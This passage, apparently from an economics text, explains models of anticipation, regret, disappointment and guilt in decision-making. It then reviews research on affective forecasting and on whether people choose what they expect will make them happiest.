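where b stands for her present beliefs, including when she expects to learn more, a(b) for how it feels to hold them, and E[u(x)] for the ordinary expected utility of the result.

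Suppose a woman has a 10 per cent chance of carrying an illness, and early treatment is worth 50 units of utility to her if she has it. A free and accurate test is then worth 0.1 × 50 = 5, so she would take it if emotions played no part. But she rarely thinks about the illness, so dread lowers her utility by only 2 if she is not tested. If she is tested, she will think about little else for a fortnight until the letter comes, which lowers her utility by 8. Testing is therefore worth 5 − 8 = −3 and not testing is worth −2, so she declines. She would accept the same test if the clinic gave results on the spot. In ordinary expected utility theory, free information cannot make a lone decision-maker worse off, because she can always ignore it. That result fails here because she cannot ignore the fear she feels while waiting.

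The example leaves out how she would feel after a bad result. If her dread would be 40 when she was certain of the illness, and dread were proportional to probability, then it would be 4 at a 10 per cent risk. Learning the truth would leave her average dread unchanged, since 10 per cent of 40 is also 4. But her dread now is only 2, because she can put a small risk out of her mind, so learning the truth would raise it to 4 on average. A person who magnifies small risks would have a reason to find out, because doing so would lower their average dread.

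Emily Oster and colleagues reported in 2013 that few people at risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test for it, although the test is accurate and costs them little. They attributed this to people's wish to keep believing they are healthy, which is a different motive from disliking the wait. Fear of testing also matters for policy. NYU's *Anticipatory Utility*, a set of summaries of Caplin's research, describes a model of AIDS testing that includes this fear and a scheme designed to encourage people to test despite it.

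Caplin and Leahy also showed that anticipation can make people inconsistent over time. Suppose a man would get 4 units of pleasure from a motorbike ride on Saturday but suffer 6 units of dread during the week before it. On Monday he would like to rule out the ride, but by Saturday the dread is in the past, so he would rather go. Since he knows this on Monday, he dreads the ride unless he makes it impossible, for example by lending somebody the bike.

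### Regret and disappointment

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory of regret in 1982, the same year as Bell. If a person receives x and would have received y by choosing differently, her utility is

c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y)).

Here c(x) is how good x would be if she got it without choosing, and R is the regret or rejoicing from the comparison. She works this out for each state of the world and averages the results, weighted by probability. The theory's main assumption is that large regrets hurt disproportionately.

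Suppose somebody draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and three bets pay the following amounts of utility:

| Ball | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| White | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Blue | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each bet offers the same chances of 1, 2 and 3, so an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between them. Suppose instead that she feels regret equal to the square of any shortfall, and no rejoicing. If she chooses A over B, she falls short by 1 on red and by 1 on white, so her average utility is (6 − 1 − 1)/3, or about 1.33. If she chooses B over A, she falls short by 2 on blue and averages (6 − 4)/3, or about 0.67. She therefore prefers A to B. By the same arithmetic, she prefers B to C and C to A.

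These preferences are intransitive. A dealer could in principle charge her a small fee each time to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving her with her original bet and less money. Many economists regard that as proof of irrationality. Loomes and Sugden disagreed, because each bet is a different object depending on the alternative she gives up. Holding A when she could have had B exposes her to different regrets from holding A when she could have had C.

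Disappointment comes from comparing the result with what the same option might have produced. Bell and, separately, Loomes and Sugden modelled it in the mid-1980s. In a simple version, a person subtracts a fixed fraction of any shortfall from the option's expected utility, which is enough to produce the choices Allais found. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 10 and $5 million has a utility of 12, and each unit of shortfall subtracts 0.6.

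Suppose a person assigns a utility of 0 to nothing, 10 to $1 million and 12 to $5 million, and values a gamble at its expected utility minus 0.6 times the average shortfall below it. A gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing has an expected utility of 10.1, slightly above the 10 for a certain million. Its average shortfall is 0.01 × 10.1 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.19, which lowers its value to about 9.99, so she takes the certain million. For the long shots, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 1.2 − 0.65 = 0.55 and an 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 1.1 − 0.59 = 0.51, so she picks the chance of $5 million.

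Regret has proved hard to isolate in the laboratory. Loomes and Sugden (1987) noted that much of the evidence against expected utility came from experiments that could not test regret or disappointment directly, and ran one designed to do so. Starmer and Sugden (1993) found that people give more weight to a result when the experimenter lists it as two separate events, which accounted for much of what earlier experiments had interpreted as regret. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue later measured regret theory for each participant while controlling for this effect. They still found a disproportionate aversion to large regrets, but they also found deviations from the theory, which they attributed to mental shortcuts and to people judging results against a reference point.

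### Guilt and what other people expect

Guilt often depends on what someone else expected. In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which payoffs depend on players' beliefs as well as their actions. In equilibrium, each player chooses the best action given her beliefs, and those beliefs are correct.

Say that Ann has left Ben in charge of £10, and he can either give her £5 or keep it all. Ben thinks Ann puts a probability of q on his sharing, so she expects £5q on average. A simple guilt term, of a kind that later economists used, gives him

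money − g × (what he thinks she expected − what she gets)

whenever she gets less than he thinks she expected. If g is 1.5, keeping the money is worth 10 − 7.5q to him and sharing is worth 5. He shares if q is above two-thirds. When both of them take sharing for granted, keeping is worth only 2.5 and he shares. When neither expects it, he keeps the £10 and feels no guilt. Both are equilibria, with the same people, the same money and the same sensitivity to guilt. A utility function defined only on who ends up with how much could not produce this difference.

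Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the idea in 2006 with a game in which one player could give up $4 to benefit another who had trusted him. Without communication, 20 of 45 players did so (44 per cent). When they could first send the other player a message, 28 of 42 gave up the money (67 per cent). Charness and Dufwenberg argued that a promise raises the other person's expectations, so the player who made it feels more guilt if he lets her down.

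Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that guilt depends on what the other person expects. Christoph Vanberg (2008) switched some players' partners after the messages. Players thought a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else expected just as much as one they had promised themselves, but they did not treat her better because of it. They kept only their own promises. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) told players what their partners expected and found almost no correlation between those expectations and how generously the players behaved. People do care about keeping promises, but the formula based on expectations describes their behaviour poorly in these games.

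### Emotions felt while deciding

Regret, disappointment and guilt enter these models as expected emotions. The person forecasts, perhaps calmly, how she will feel once she knows the outcome. Immediate emotions are the ones she feels while choosing. Some arise from the decision, such as a nervous passenger's fear at the departure gate, while others have nothing to do with it. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky showed that a distressing newspaper story made readers judge even unrelated risks to be more common. Dread can be either kind, since a patient may predict that the fortnight before her appointment will be awful and also feel frightened while booking it.

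Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, treat behaviour as the joint product of two processes. An earlier paper by two of them, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2007), in *The Heat of the Moment*, had taken the same approach. Deliberation assesses options in the light of a person's broader goals, while affect here includes drives such as hunger as well as emotions. In its simplest form, the person chooses the option with the highest value of

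V(x) = U(x) + h·M(x),

where U is the value that deliberation assigns, M is the strength of the affective pull, and h is how hard it is for her to resist that pull. Tiredness, stress or a distracting task raises h. Expected regret can still appear inside U, because a person can deliberate about how she will feel tomorrow.

Suppose a student rates chocolate cake at 4 and fruit salad at 7 on reflection, but the cake has a pull of 8 and the salad only 2. If h, the weight on pull, is 0.3, the cake scores 6.4 and the salad 7.6, so she takes the salad. If h is 0.8, the cake scores 10.4 and the salad 8.6, so she takes the cake. Her choice switches at h = 0.5, although her considered view has not changed.

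Shiv and Fedorikhin, in *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, offered people this choice while they were holding a number in memory. About 63 per cent of those remembering seven digits took the cake, compared with about 41 per cent of those remembering two. Carelessness from distraction would not explain this result, because it would bring the share closer to half, not well above it. The number of digits also mattered less when people saw photographs of the desserts instead of real ones. This fits the model, since a picture of a cake is presumably less tempting than a real cake.

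### Can emotion terms fit anything?

An economist who may add any feeling she likes to a model can explain any choice. If a man takes the worse-paid of two jobs, she can say he would have felt guilty in the other, and if he takes the better-paid one, she can say he feared regret. In the formula U(x) = m(x) + b·f(x), she can give an unmeasured f(x) whatever value fits the choice. Combining emotions gives her even more freedom. *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment* (2010) models people who choose how optimistic to be, knowing that high hopes are pleasant beforehand but raise the risk of disappointment later. A modeller who could set the weights on savouring and disappointment afresh for each person could explain either optimism or pessimism.

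Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, recalled that his work on psychological forces had left him "obsessed with testability". Testability is more of a worry for the general strategy of adding feelings than for particular models, which rule out a good deal once the modeller has fixed the form of the emotion term. In regret theory, for example, if every payoff of bet B in the table above is raised by 0.1, B offers strictly better odds than A, yet with the same regret term the person still picks A, by about 1.2 to 0.9. Hardly any other theory of choice predicts that somebody will knowingly take the worse odds, and *Similarity Judgments in Choice under Uncertainty* (1998) calls such predictions unique and controversial. It also offers a rival interpretation based on how similar the payoffs look, so even if people do take the worse odds, regret need not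 be the reason.

The guilt experiments answer the objection better, because a model made a definite prediction and did badly, which would not happen to a theory that could fit anything. Critics can fairly demand that a modeller either estimate the emotion term in one setting and use it unchanged in another, or measure the feeling separately from the choice. *Models of affective decision-making* (2016) took the second approach. People rated how they felt about winning and losing various sums, and a model built from these ratings predicted their gambles better than existing models based on the value of the money alone.

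### Which terms count towards welfare?

For a hedonist, any feeling a person has counts towards her welfare, according to its intensity and duration. Baucells and Bellezza (2016), in *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall*, accordingly compute total utility over the time before, during and after an event. Savouring and dread therefore count, even when the feared illness never comes. But when the patient decides whether to be tested, she can only forecast how the wait will feel. If the fortnight's wait would have lowered her utility by 5 instead of the 8 she forecast, testing would have had a total utility of 0, and declining leaves her 2 units worse off.

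Expected regret has a weaker claim to count in welfare. The man who takes £30 to avoid regretting the coin toss never feels that regret, and if nobody tosses the coin, he never learns what he missed. His fear of regret explains his choice, but his welfare includes only the effects of the money and whatever he actually feels, so the avoided regret should not be subtracted from it.

People may also give some feelings more weight than others when they choose. *Models of affective decision-making* attributes people's reluctance to risk losses to the extra weight they give to feelings about losses. The feelings themselves were no stronger for losses than for gains, so an economist who inferred the size of the pain from people's choices would overstate it. *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences* (2026) finds, from survey data, that people feel more displeasure from anticipating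 losses than pleasure from anticipating equal gains. Both results can be true, since anticipating a loss may feel worse than experiencing it, but a measure of welfare would need to record anticipation and experience separately.

If Ben keeps the money and feels guilty, a classical utilitarian counts both his discomfort and Ann's loss. If he shares because he thinks he owes it to her, the g in his utility function represents a moral motive, and sharing may not have spared him any suffering. Deciding what to count is even harder when merely being asked to give makes a person feel guilty.

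The pull M in the two-process model mainly explains behaviour. Someone can strongly crave cake that she will barely enjoy, so M does not measure the pleasure she gets, though the craving counts against her welfare if it is unpleasant. A preference theorist might instead count it as good for a man that he has avoided a regret he wanted to avoid, whether or not he would ever have felt it, and give no weight to a craving he wishes he did not have.

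## How well do people predict their own feelings?

The patient who declines a test because she dreads the wait and the man who takes £30 to spare himself regret are both relying on predictions of their own feelings. Psychologists call making such predictions affective forecasting. If people forecast well, an economist can learn something about their future experience from what they choose. But people who forecast badly may choose carefully and still end up less happy than they could have been.

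The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) divides a forecast into four parts: valence (whether an event will feel good or bad), the specific emotion, its intensity and its duration. People are very accurate about valence. The disagreement is mostly about intensity and duration. The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate either one. People with this bias are less unhappy after a bad event than they expected, and less happy after a good one.

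### Breakups and tenure decisions

To test forecasts, researchers choose an event, such as an election or an exam, and ask people how happy they expect to be at some point after it. When that point arrives, they ask the same people how happy they are and compare the two ratings. Some researchers instead compare the forecasts with ratings from different people who have already been through the event. This can save years of waiting, but the two groups may have differed to begin with.

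The two best-known studies in *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared some people's predictions of their own happiness with other people's reports of theirs. In the first, 532 psychology students at the University of Texas rated their happiness from 1 to 7. The 334 who were single also predicted how happy they would be six months after starting a relationship, and the 194 who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one. In the second, 33 assistant professors at the same university predicted their happiness in the years after winning or failing to win tenure, a permanent post. The researchers compared these predictions with reports from 67 former assistant professors, 20 of whom had failed to get tenure.

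| Event | Average forecast | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| New relationship (up to six months) | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Breakup (up to two months) | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Tenure won, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure refused, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure won, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Tenure refused, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The single students accurately predicted how they would feel in a relationship. The students who had never had a breakup were much too pessimistic about how they would feel after one, by about a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. When they made their predictions, they were about as happy as students who had recently been through a breakup. Some of the gap may arise because they may have imagined being left, while some of the students who had been through a breakup had ended the relationship themselves.

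Hardly any assistant professor wants to be refused tenure, so the second study avoids this problem. Forecasters expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points over the first five years. Among people who had been through it, the difference was about 0.5, which could easily be due to chance. Only seven of them had failed to get tenure in the previous five years. The 95 per cent confidence interval for those seven people's average runs from about 2.9 to 6.5, so their results alone do not rule out the forecast of 3.4. Gilbert and colleagues also warned about the small numbers. Stronger support comes from their four further studies, which found the same tendency for an election defeat, unflattering personality feedback, an account of a child's death and rejection by an employer.

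### Why forecasts go wrong

People are good at explaining away disappointments. A man whose fiancée leaves him, for example, may soon decide that she was never right for him. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system, and argue that people leave them out of their forecasts because the habits work best unnoticed. This neglect should affect only forecasts about bad events, since people work to repair bad moods but do not work in the same way to improve good ones. The students' forecasts fit this explanation, but the professors also overestimated how happy winning tenure would make them, so neglect cannot be the only cause of forecasting errors.

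In an experiment on job rejection, some people were turned down by a single interviewer, whom they could easily dismiss as incompetent, and others by a panel, whose verdict was harder to explain away. People expected to feel equally bad for equally long in both cases, but those rejected by the single interviewer recovered sooner.

Another cause is focalism, essentially the focusing illusion that leads residents to exaggerate how much street noise matters. In 2000, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that college football fans overestimated how much a win or loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Fans who first considered the time they would spend on classes, friends and meals over the following days made more moderate forecasts, though still not fully accurate.

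People also underestimate adaptation when they start from their first reaction and adjust too little for the passage of time. Someone who imagines losing his job pictures the day he leaves and assumes he will feel only a little better three months later. Gilbert and colleagues suggest further causes, including false theories about what makes people happy, which persist partly because people misremember how they felt. Some forecasts may also be useful exaggerations. A student who tells herself that failing algebra would ruin her life may be trying to make herself study, so an economist should not treat her effort as a measure of how unhappy failure would make her.

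### Feelings about an event and feelings in general

Most forecasting studies ask people to imagine an event and say how happy they will be "in general" afterwards. Later the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people interpret these as two different questions. Someone who has just imagined an election defeat assumes the researcher wants to know how she will feel about the defeat.

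Suppose that before an election, a researcher asks Rosa how happy she would be in general three days after her candidate lost, on a scale from 1 to 9. She answers 3, which is how she expects to feel when she thinks about the result. Her candidate loses, and three days later she spends two of her sixteen waking hours thinking about the election, at a happiness of 3, and the other fourteen on work, friends and dinner, at 7. Her average happiness that day is (2 × 3 + 14 × 7)/16 = 6.5.

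| What Rosa predicts | Forecast | What she later reports | Report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her feelings about the result | 3 | Her happiness in general | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Her feelings about the result | 3 | Her feelings about the result | 3 | 0 |
| Her happiness in general, if she expects to spend eight hours thinking about the election | 5 | Her happiness in general | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The gap of 3.5 comes entirely from the wording, because Rosa was right about how the result would make her feel. The gap of 1.5 comes from focalism, because she understood the question but expected to brood for eight hours and brooded for only two. A researcher who sees only a forecast and a report cannot tell which error produced the gap.

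Levine and colleagues tested this with the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the election, 394 students with a preferred candidate predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Half were asked about their happiness in general and half about their happiness with the result. With either wording, Obama's supporters predicted an average of about 7.5 out of 9, and John McCain's supporters about 3.

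How accurate people's predictions appeared depended greatly on the wording of the later question. One to three days after Obama won, McCain's supporters who rated their happiness in general were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted, while Obama's supporters were 0.48 standard deviations less happy than predicted. Among students who rated their feelings about the result, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's were slightly happier than expected, by 0.17 standard deviations.

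Forecasts also correlated with later feelings about the result at .89, compared with .30 for happiness in general. The .89 is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because it combines supporters of both candidates. People could predict roughly how they would feel just by knowing which side they were on, and that alone would produce a high correlation.

In a second study, Levine and colleagues asked 200 students how they had understood the forecasting question. Of those asked about their general happiness, 75 to 81 per cent, depending on how the researchers phrased the alternatives, said they had taken it to mean their feelings about the election. These students predicted more happiness from a win than those who had read the question correctly. In a third study, on exam grades, students' forecasts of general happiness became less extreme when they first answered separate questions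 about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. The average forecast fell from 8.4 to 7.4 for a better grade than expected, and rose from 4.3 to 5.1 for a worse one.

Levine and colleagues also conducted a meta-analysis of earlier studies and concluded that the usual procedure inflates the bias. Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis had left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, classified studies badly, miscoded some, and combined conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern held after they made the exclusions and changes their critics recommended.

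The experiments on wording are good evidence that many published gaps are too large. But people can also confuse the two questions when they make real decisions. A man who wants a new car probably pictures himself driving it, not sitting at his desk while it is parked. He may be right about how driving it will feel and still pay too much, because he will spend most of his time doing something else. To estimate total utility, he needs to know how strong the feeling will be and how much of his time it will occupy. Levine and colleagues did not set out to test forecasts of how long feelings last.

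General happiness also leaves out some of what matters. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their day-to-day feelings had not changed, but when asked about the attacks they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. A hedonist should count those feelings because people felt them, even if they were too infrequent to affect the average.

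### Average errors and good guesses

People can forecast their feelings badly even when their average error is zero. Suppose Ann predicts 4 and feels 8, while Bill predicts 8 and feels 4. Their errors cancel out, but each was wrong by four points. Forecasts can also be wrong for everyone and still rank people correctly. If four people predict 2, 3, 4 and 5 and then feel 4, 5, 6 and 7, each is wrong by two points, but their forecasts put them in the right order. Psychologists call the size of the error absolute accuracy and the correlation between predicted and actual feelings relative accuracy.

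In 2012 Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed earlier studies and concluded that people predict their feelings inaccurately in absolute terms but reasonably accurately in relative terms. Levine and colleagues give the mean correlation between predicted and later feelings as .28 across 16 studies. Forecasts therefore accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in later feelings, so "reasonably accurately" is generous. Noisy ratings and ambiguous questions would both lower the correlation, so people may predict their feelings somewhat better than this.

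Even a high correlation across people between predicted and actual feelings might not help anyone choose between two options, because a person choosing needs to know which option will feel better for her. Cheerful people tend to predict happy days and then have them, which produces a correlation even if none of them can tell in advance which of their own days will be good or bad.

*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well people predict their usual feelings and how well they predict changes from day to day. Each evening for a week, 209 people in Australia predicted how they would feel the next day, using scales from 0 to 100. The next day they received up to nine phone prompts to rate how they felt at that moment. People whose forecasts were 10 points more positive than other people's felt about 8 points more positive.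 But when a person forecast a day 10 points more positive than her own average, it was only 2.6 points more positive. The figures for negative feelings were almost the same. Noise in the ratings probably makes people's forecasts look less accurate than they are, but people were clearly better at predicting how positive or negative they usually felt compared with others than how a particular day would differ from their own average.

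The average errors were small. People overestimated their positive feelings for the next day by 3.3 points and their negative feelings by 5.7. They did worse over longer periods, overestimating their negative feelings for the coming week by 16 points. The errors were smaller when Moeck and colleagues compared the forecasts with summaries people wrote at the end of the day or week, and the error for the next day's negative feelings disappeared. People may be predicting what they will remember. A researcher who checks forecasts only against later summaries could therefore overestimate how well people predict experienced utility.

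Specific events may be easier to judge. In a second study by Moeck and colleagues, 69 students and Stanford alumni named, each morning for two weeks, the event they were least looking forward to that day. In the evening they reported how it had made them feel. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15. When a person expected an event to cause one point more negative feeling than usual, it caused about half a point more. However, people reported their feelings from memory, and just after saying whether the event had gone as expected, which may have influenced their answers.

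Other studies of ordinary events have also found modest errors. In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, Christophe and Hansenne (2021) asked 295 people how they would feel about a personal event due in four weeks, such as a grandson's first birthday or breaking bad medical news to relatives, then phoned them within eight hours of the event to ask how they felt. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), the average forecast was 7.0 and the average report 7.5, so people felt better than they had expected. The gap was larger for negative events, which means people overestimated how bad those events would feel, as the impact bias predicts. Christophe and Hansenne instead describe the result as underestimating the intensity of feeling.

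Kaplan, Winslow and colleagues (2020), in *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?*, found no consistent bias when 214 American workers forecast how they would feel during 767 tasks. Their forecasts of positive feelings missed by an average of about 0.7 on a five-point scale, but were about as likely to be too high as too low.

Accuracy may also depend on which emotion people predict. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, reviewed recent studies to see whether researchers had asked about particular emotions, such as pride or fear, or about broad positive and negative feeling. They could not show that one approach produces larger errors, because hardly any study had compared the two. Of the 21 results for negative feelings in their table, 16 are overestimates. The results for positive feelings include six overestimates and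 six underestimates. This count ignores the size and quality of the studies, but it suggests that people reliably overestimate how bad they will feel and show no consistent error in either direction when predicting good feelings.

Some of these studies found that people overestimate their future regret and guilt, the feelings that economists add to models of choice. The weight a person gives regret in a decision is therefore a poor guide to how much the regret would hurt.

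### Marriage, bereavement and parenthood

In 2019 the economists Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer studied people's predictions after major life events, using a long-running German survey that had asked people each year how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. They compared the forecasts people made after being widowed, getting married, losing a job or becoming disabled with what the same people reported five years later. The forecasts were systematically wrong. For widowhood, marriage and job loss, this was partly because people had not foreseen how far they would adapt.

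This is stronger evidence than the tenure study in some ways, because it follows the same people over time and concerns events they have been through. A widow already knows what bereavement is like, so ignorance of it can't explain why she misjudges the next five years. But her forecast of life satisfaction may be wrong because her standards have changed, and her daily feelings may not have followed the same course as her life satisfaction.

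The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that for some decisions, people cannot predict how they will feel at all. She calls an experience transformative if a person can know what it is like only by having it and it also changes what that person cares about most. Her main example is becoming a parent. A childless woman cannot imagine how motherhood would feel to her, and even if she could, she would be judging it by preferences that motherhood may replace.

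Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested Paul's claim using studies from Levine and colleagues' review. They reasoned that if Paul were right, people should make larger errors when predicting their feelings about transformative experiences, such as a serious illness, than about ordinary ones, such as a football game. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for ordinary ones. They concluded that transformative experiences are no harder to forecast.

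Only four of the 48 studies concerned transformative experiences, and the other 44 concerned ordinary ones. Mathony and Messerli also appear to have treated the 5,030 participants, instead of the 48 studies, as the independent observations in their statistical test, which would make the two averages look more precise than they are. Paul's point about the individual could also hold even if the average errors are equal. Parenthood might delight one woman and exhaust another, and the average error could be small even if neither could tell beforehand how she would feel. Still, the comparison makes it harder to claim that people predict their feelings about ordinary events well and fail only with life-changing ones.

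### What the errors mean for measuring welfare

When people mispredict their feelings, their choices are weaker evidence of how happy they will be, though not every error leads to a bad choice. If a woman expects every event to affect her twice as much as it will, she still ranks her options correctly.

Misjudging feelings by different proportions is worse than misjudging them all by the same proportion. Suppose a worker can keep her present job for another year and then lose it, or take a secure job with a long commute. She thinks losing the job would reduce her happiness by 40 units and the commute would reduce it by 25, so she takes the secure job. If she is right about the commute but would adapt to losing her job, so that her true loss would be only 20 units, her choice leaves her 5 units worse off. Had she predicted double the true loss for both, 40 and 50 units, she would have correctly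 kept her present job.

Even if people misjudge all their future feelings by the same proportion, the error distorts how much they will pay. Someone who expects twice as much pleasure from any holiday as he will get may choose the best one on offer and still spend too much on holidays. His spending would then be poor evidence of how much pleasure they give him.

The same errors count against measures of happiness that rely on predicted feelings. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues recorded the moods of 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people over a week and found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people had expected them to be much less happy. A health service that relied on healthy people's predictions would therefore overestimate how much kidney failure affects mood. For similar reasons, the Happier Lives Institute argues that anyone comparing the world's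 problems should collect data on happiness instead of relying on intuitions about it. Ratings from people living through an experience avoid the forecasting error, but someone still has to judge whether the next group will react the same way.

The dialysis patients' moods do not show that wanting a working kidney is a mistake. A patient may want one so that she can travel or live to see her grandchildren grow up, whether or not she expects it to improve her average mood. An assistant professor may want tenure so that he can finish a long book that nobody else would pay him to write. If he also expects to be much happier, the evidence is a reason to revise that expectation, but not to doubt that the book is worth writing. Paul suggests that people might choose parenthood partly to discover what it is like, which would be a reason to have a child even if doing so did not make them happier.

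The case is different when the preference depends on the forecast. If the professor wants tenure only because he thinks it will make him happy for years, then learning that it won't removes his reason for wanting it. A preference theorist who discounts desires based on false beliefs can accept this without becoming a hedonist. To apply her view, she would have to find out why he wants tenure, and she can't learn that from his decision to pursue it.

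## Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

People such as the professor who wants tenure so that he can finish his book may pass up the option that would make them happiest, even if they forecast their feelings perfectly. To find such cases, researchers compare what a person chooses with what she expects, at the time, to make her happiest. Even if her forecast is wrong, the error can't explain why she chose against it.

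### More sleep or more money

For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. They wrote 13 scenarios with two options each. In one, the choice is between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep on a work night, and an otherwise identical job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only about six hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life. Some versions asked instead about life satisfaction, or about how happy the person would feel in a typical week.

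On average, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The table gives percentages for some of the scenarios. The students' figures leave out anyone who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First or second option | Respondents | Same answer to both questions | Happier with first, chose second | Happier with second, chose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more money | Denver patients | 87 | 12 | 1 |
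| More sleep or more money | National sample | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| More sleep or more money | Students | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Sociable or selective college | Students | 75 | 22 | 3 |
| Interesting or career-advancing internship | Students | 62 | 35 | 3 |
| Apple or orange | Students | 95 | 3 | 2 |

Careless answers would produce some disagreements between people's choices and their predicted happiness, but probably not such lopsided ones. The fruit scenario was a check on the method, since little except enjoyment depends on the choice. Disagreements there were rare and went in both directions. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured the money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

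The 83 per cent depends on which trade-offs the researchers offered. Some Denver patients chose between a well-paid career and one that would leave a legacy, at three different salaries. At any one salary, about 12 per cent chose the option they expected to be worse for their well-being, but 22 per cent did so at one or more of the three. But asking the same person which option she would choose and which would make her happier may encourage her to give different answers. When different people answered the two questions, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

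The students also rated the options on 11 other aspects of life. Their own expected happiness accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their choices, the other 11 aspects together for 21 per cent, and all 12 for 41 per cent. With the other aspects held constant, an option rated one point higher for happiness on a seven-point scale scored 0.46 points higher on the six-point choice scale. The corresponding figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Aspects near the top of the questionnaire received more weight, so the ranking of these smaller influences is uncertain.

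Happiness explained less of the students' bigger decisions. For the internship, it explained 24 per cent of the variation, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37 per cent. The assumption that people choose what they expect to make them happiest will therefore predict choices of fruit better than choices of career.

### Where medical graduates want to train

Choosing a job on a questionnaire has no consequences, and a respondent may misjudge what she would do if somebody offered her the extra $60,000. Real choices can also be misleading, since temptation or pressure from others may lead her to take a job she doesn't want.

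Most American medical graduates make a real choice that avoids many of these problems when they apply for a hospital residency, which lasts several years. After interviews, students and programmes rank each other, and a national system matches them. Students think about their rankings for months, and the system gives them almost no reason to misreport their preferences.

In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin and the same three colleagues (2014) surveyed 561 of these students after they had submitted their rankings but before they knew where they would train. The students rated their top four programmes on how happy they expected to feel there on a typical day, how satisfied they would be with their lives, and where the programme would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They also rated features such as prestige, location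 and social life from 1 to 100.

The researchers then estimated how much weight each feature had in the rankings and in the forecasts. Suppose one programme has 20 points more prestige than another and is otherwise identical. In their model, the probability that a student puts it higher is

e^(0.2β) / (1 + e^(0.2β)),

where β is the weight of prestige. In the students' actual rankings β was 2.5, which gives a probability of 62 per cent. In their forecasts of daily happiness it was 0, which gives 50 per cent. So students preferred a prestigious programme even though they did not expect prestige to make their days there any happier.

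Expected life satisfaction came closer to their choices but still differed a good deal. Based on the students' rankings, a programme that lost 10 points of prestige would need about 16 more points for social life to stay equally attractive, but fewer than 3 would keep expected life satisfaction the same. Students also gave their partners' preferences much more weight in the rankings than in any of the forecasts.

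The students might have been accepting a few hard years in return for a happier career. To check, the researchers asked them to predict their happiness in the first ten years after the residency, in the rest of their career and in retirement. They combined these predictions with those for the residency itself, using the weights that best predicted the rankings. Prestige and partners' preferences still affected the rankings much more than they affected this combined measure. However, many students gave two programmes the same score for the distant future, so the measure may have missed small differences that mattered to them.

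Excluding ties, in 71 per cent of pairs students expected to be happier in the programme they ranked higher. They expected higher life satisfaction there in 77 per cent of pairs, and a higher place on the ladder in 80 per cent. These figures are compatible with very different weights, because a student would prefer a programme with more prestige and a better social life whichever of the two mattered more. The students also made their forecasts after ranking the programmes and may have adjusted them to justify their choices. If so, the true gap between choice and expected well-being is larger than the survey suggests. Only about 18 per cent of the students contacted completed the survey, so its results may not hold for medical graduates in general.

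### Health or happiness

In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) had about 4,000 people in the UK and the US choose between two lives of equal length, one in which they feel happy but have poor physical health and one in which they have excellent health but do not feel happy. Each person also considered versions that replaced feeling happy with being satisfied with life or finding one's activities worthwhile. Across the three versions, 50 per cent of choices in the UK and 46 per cent in the US favoured the healthy life.

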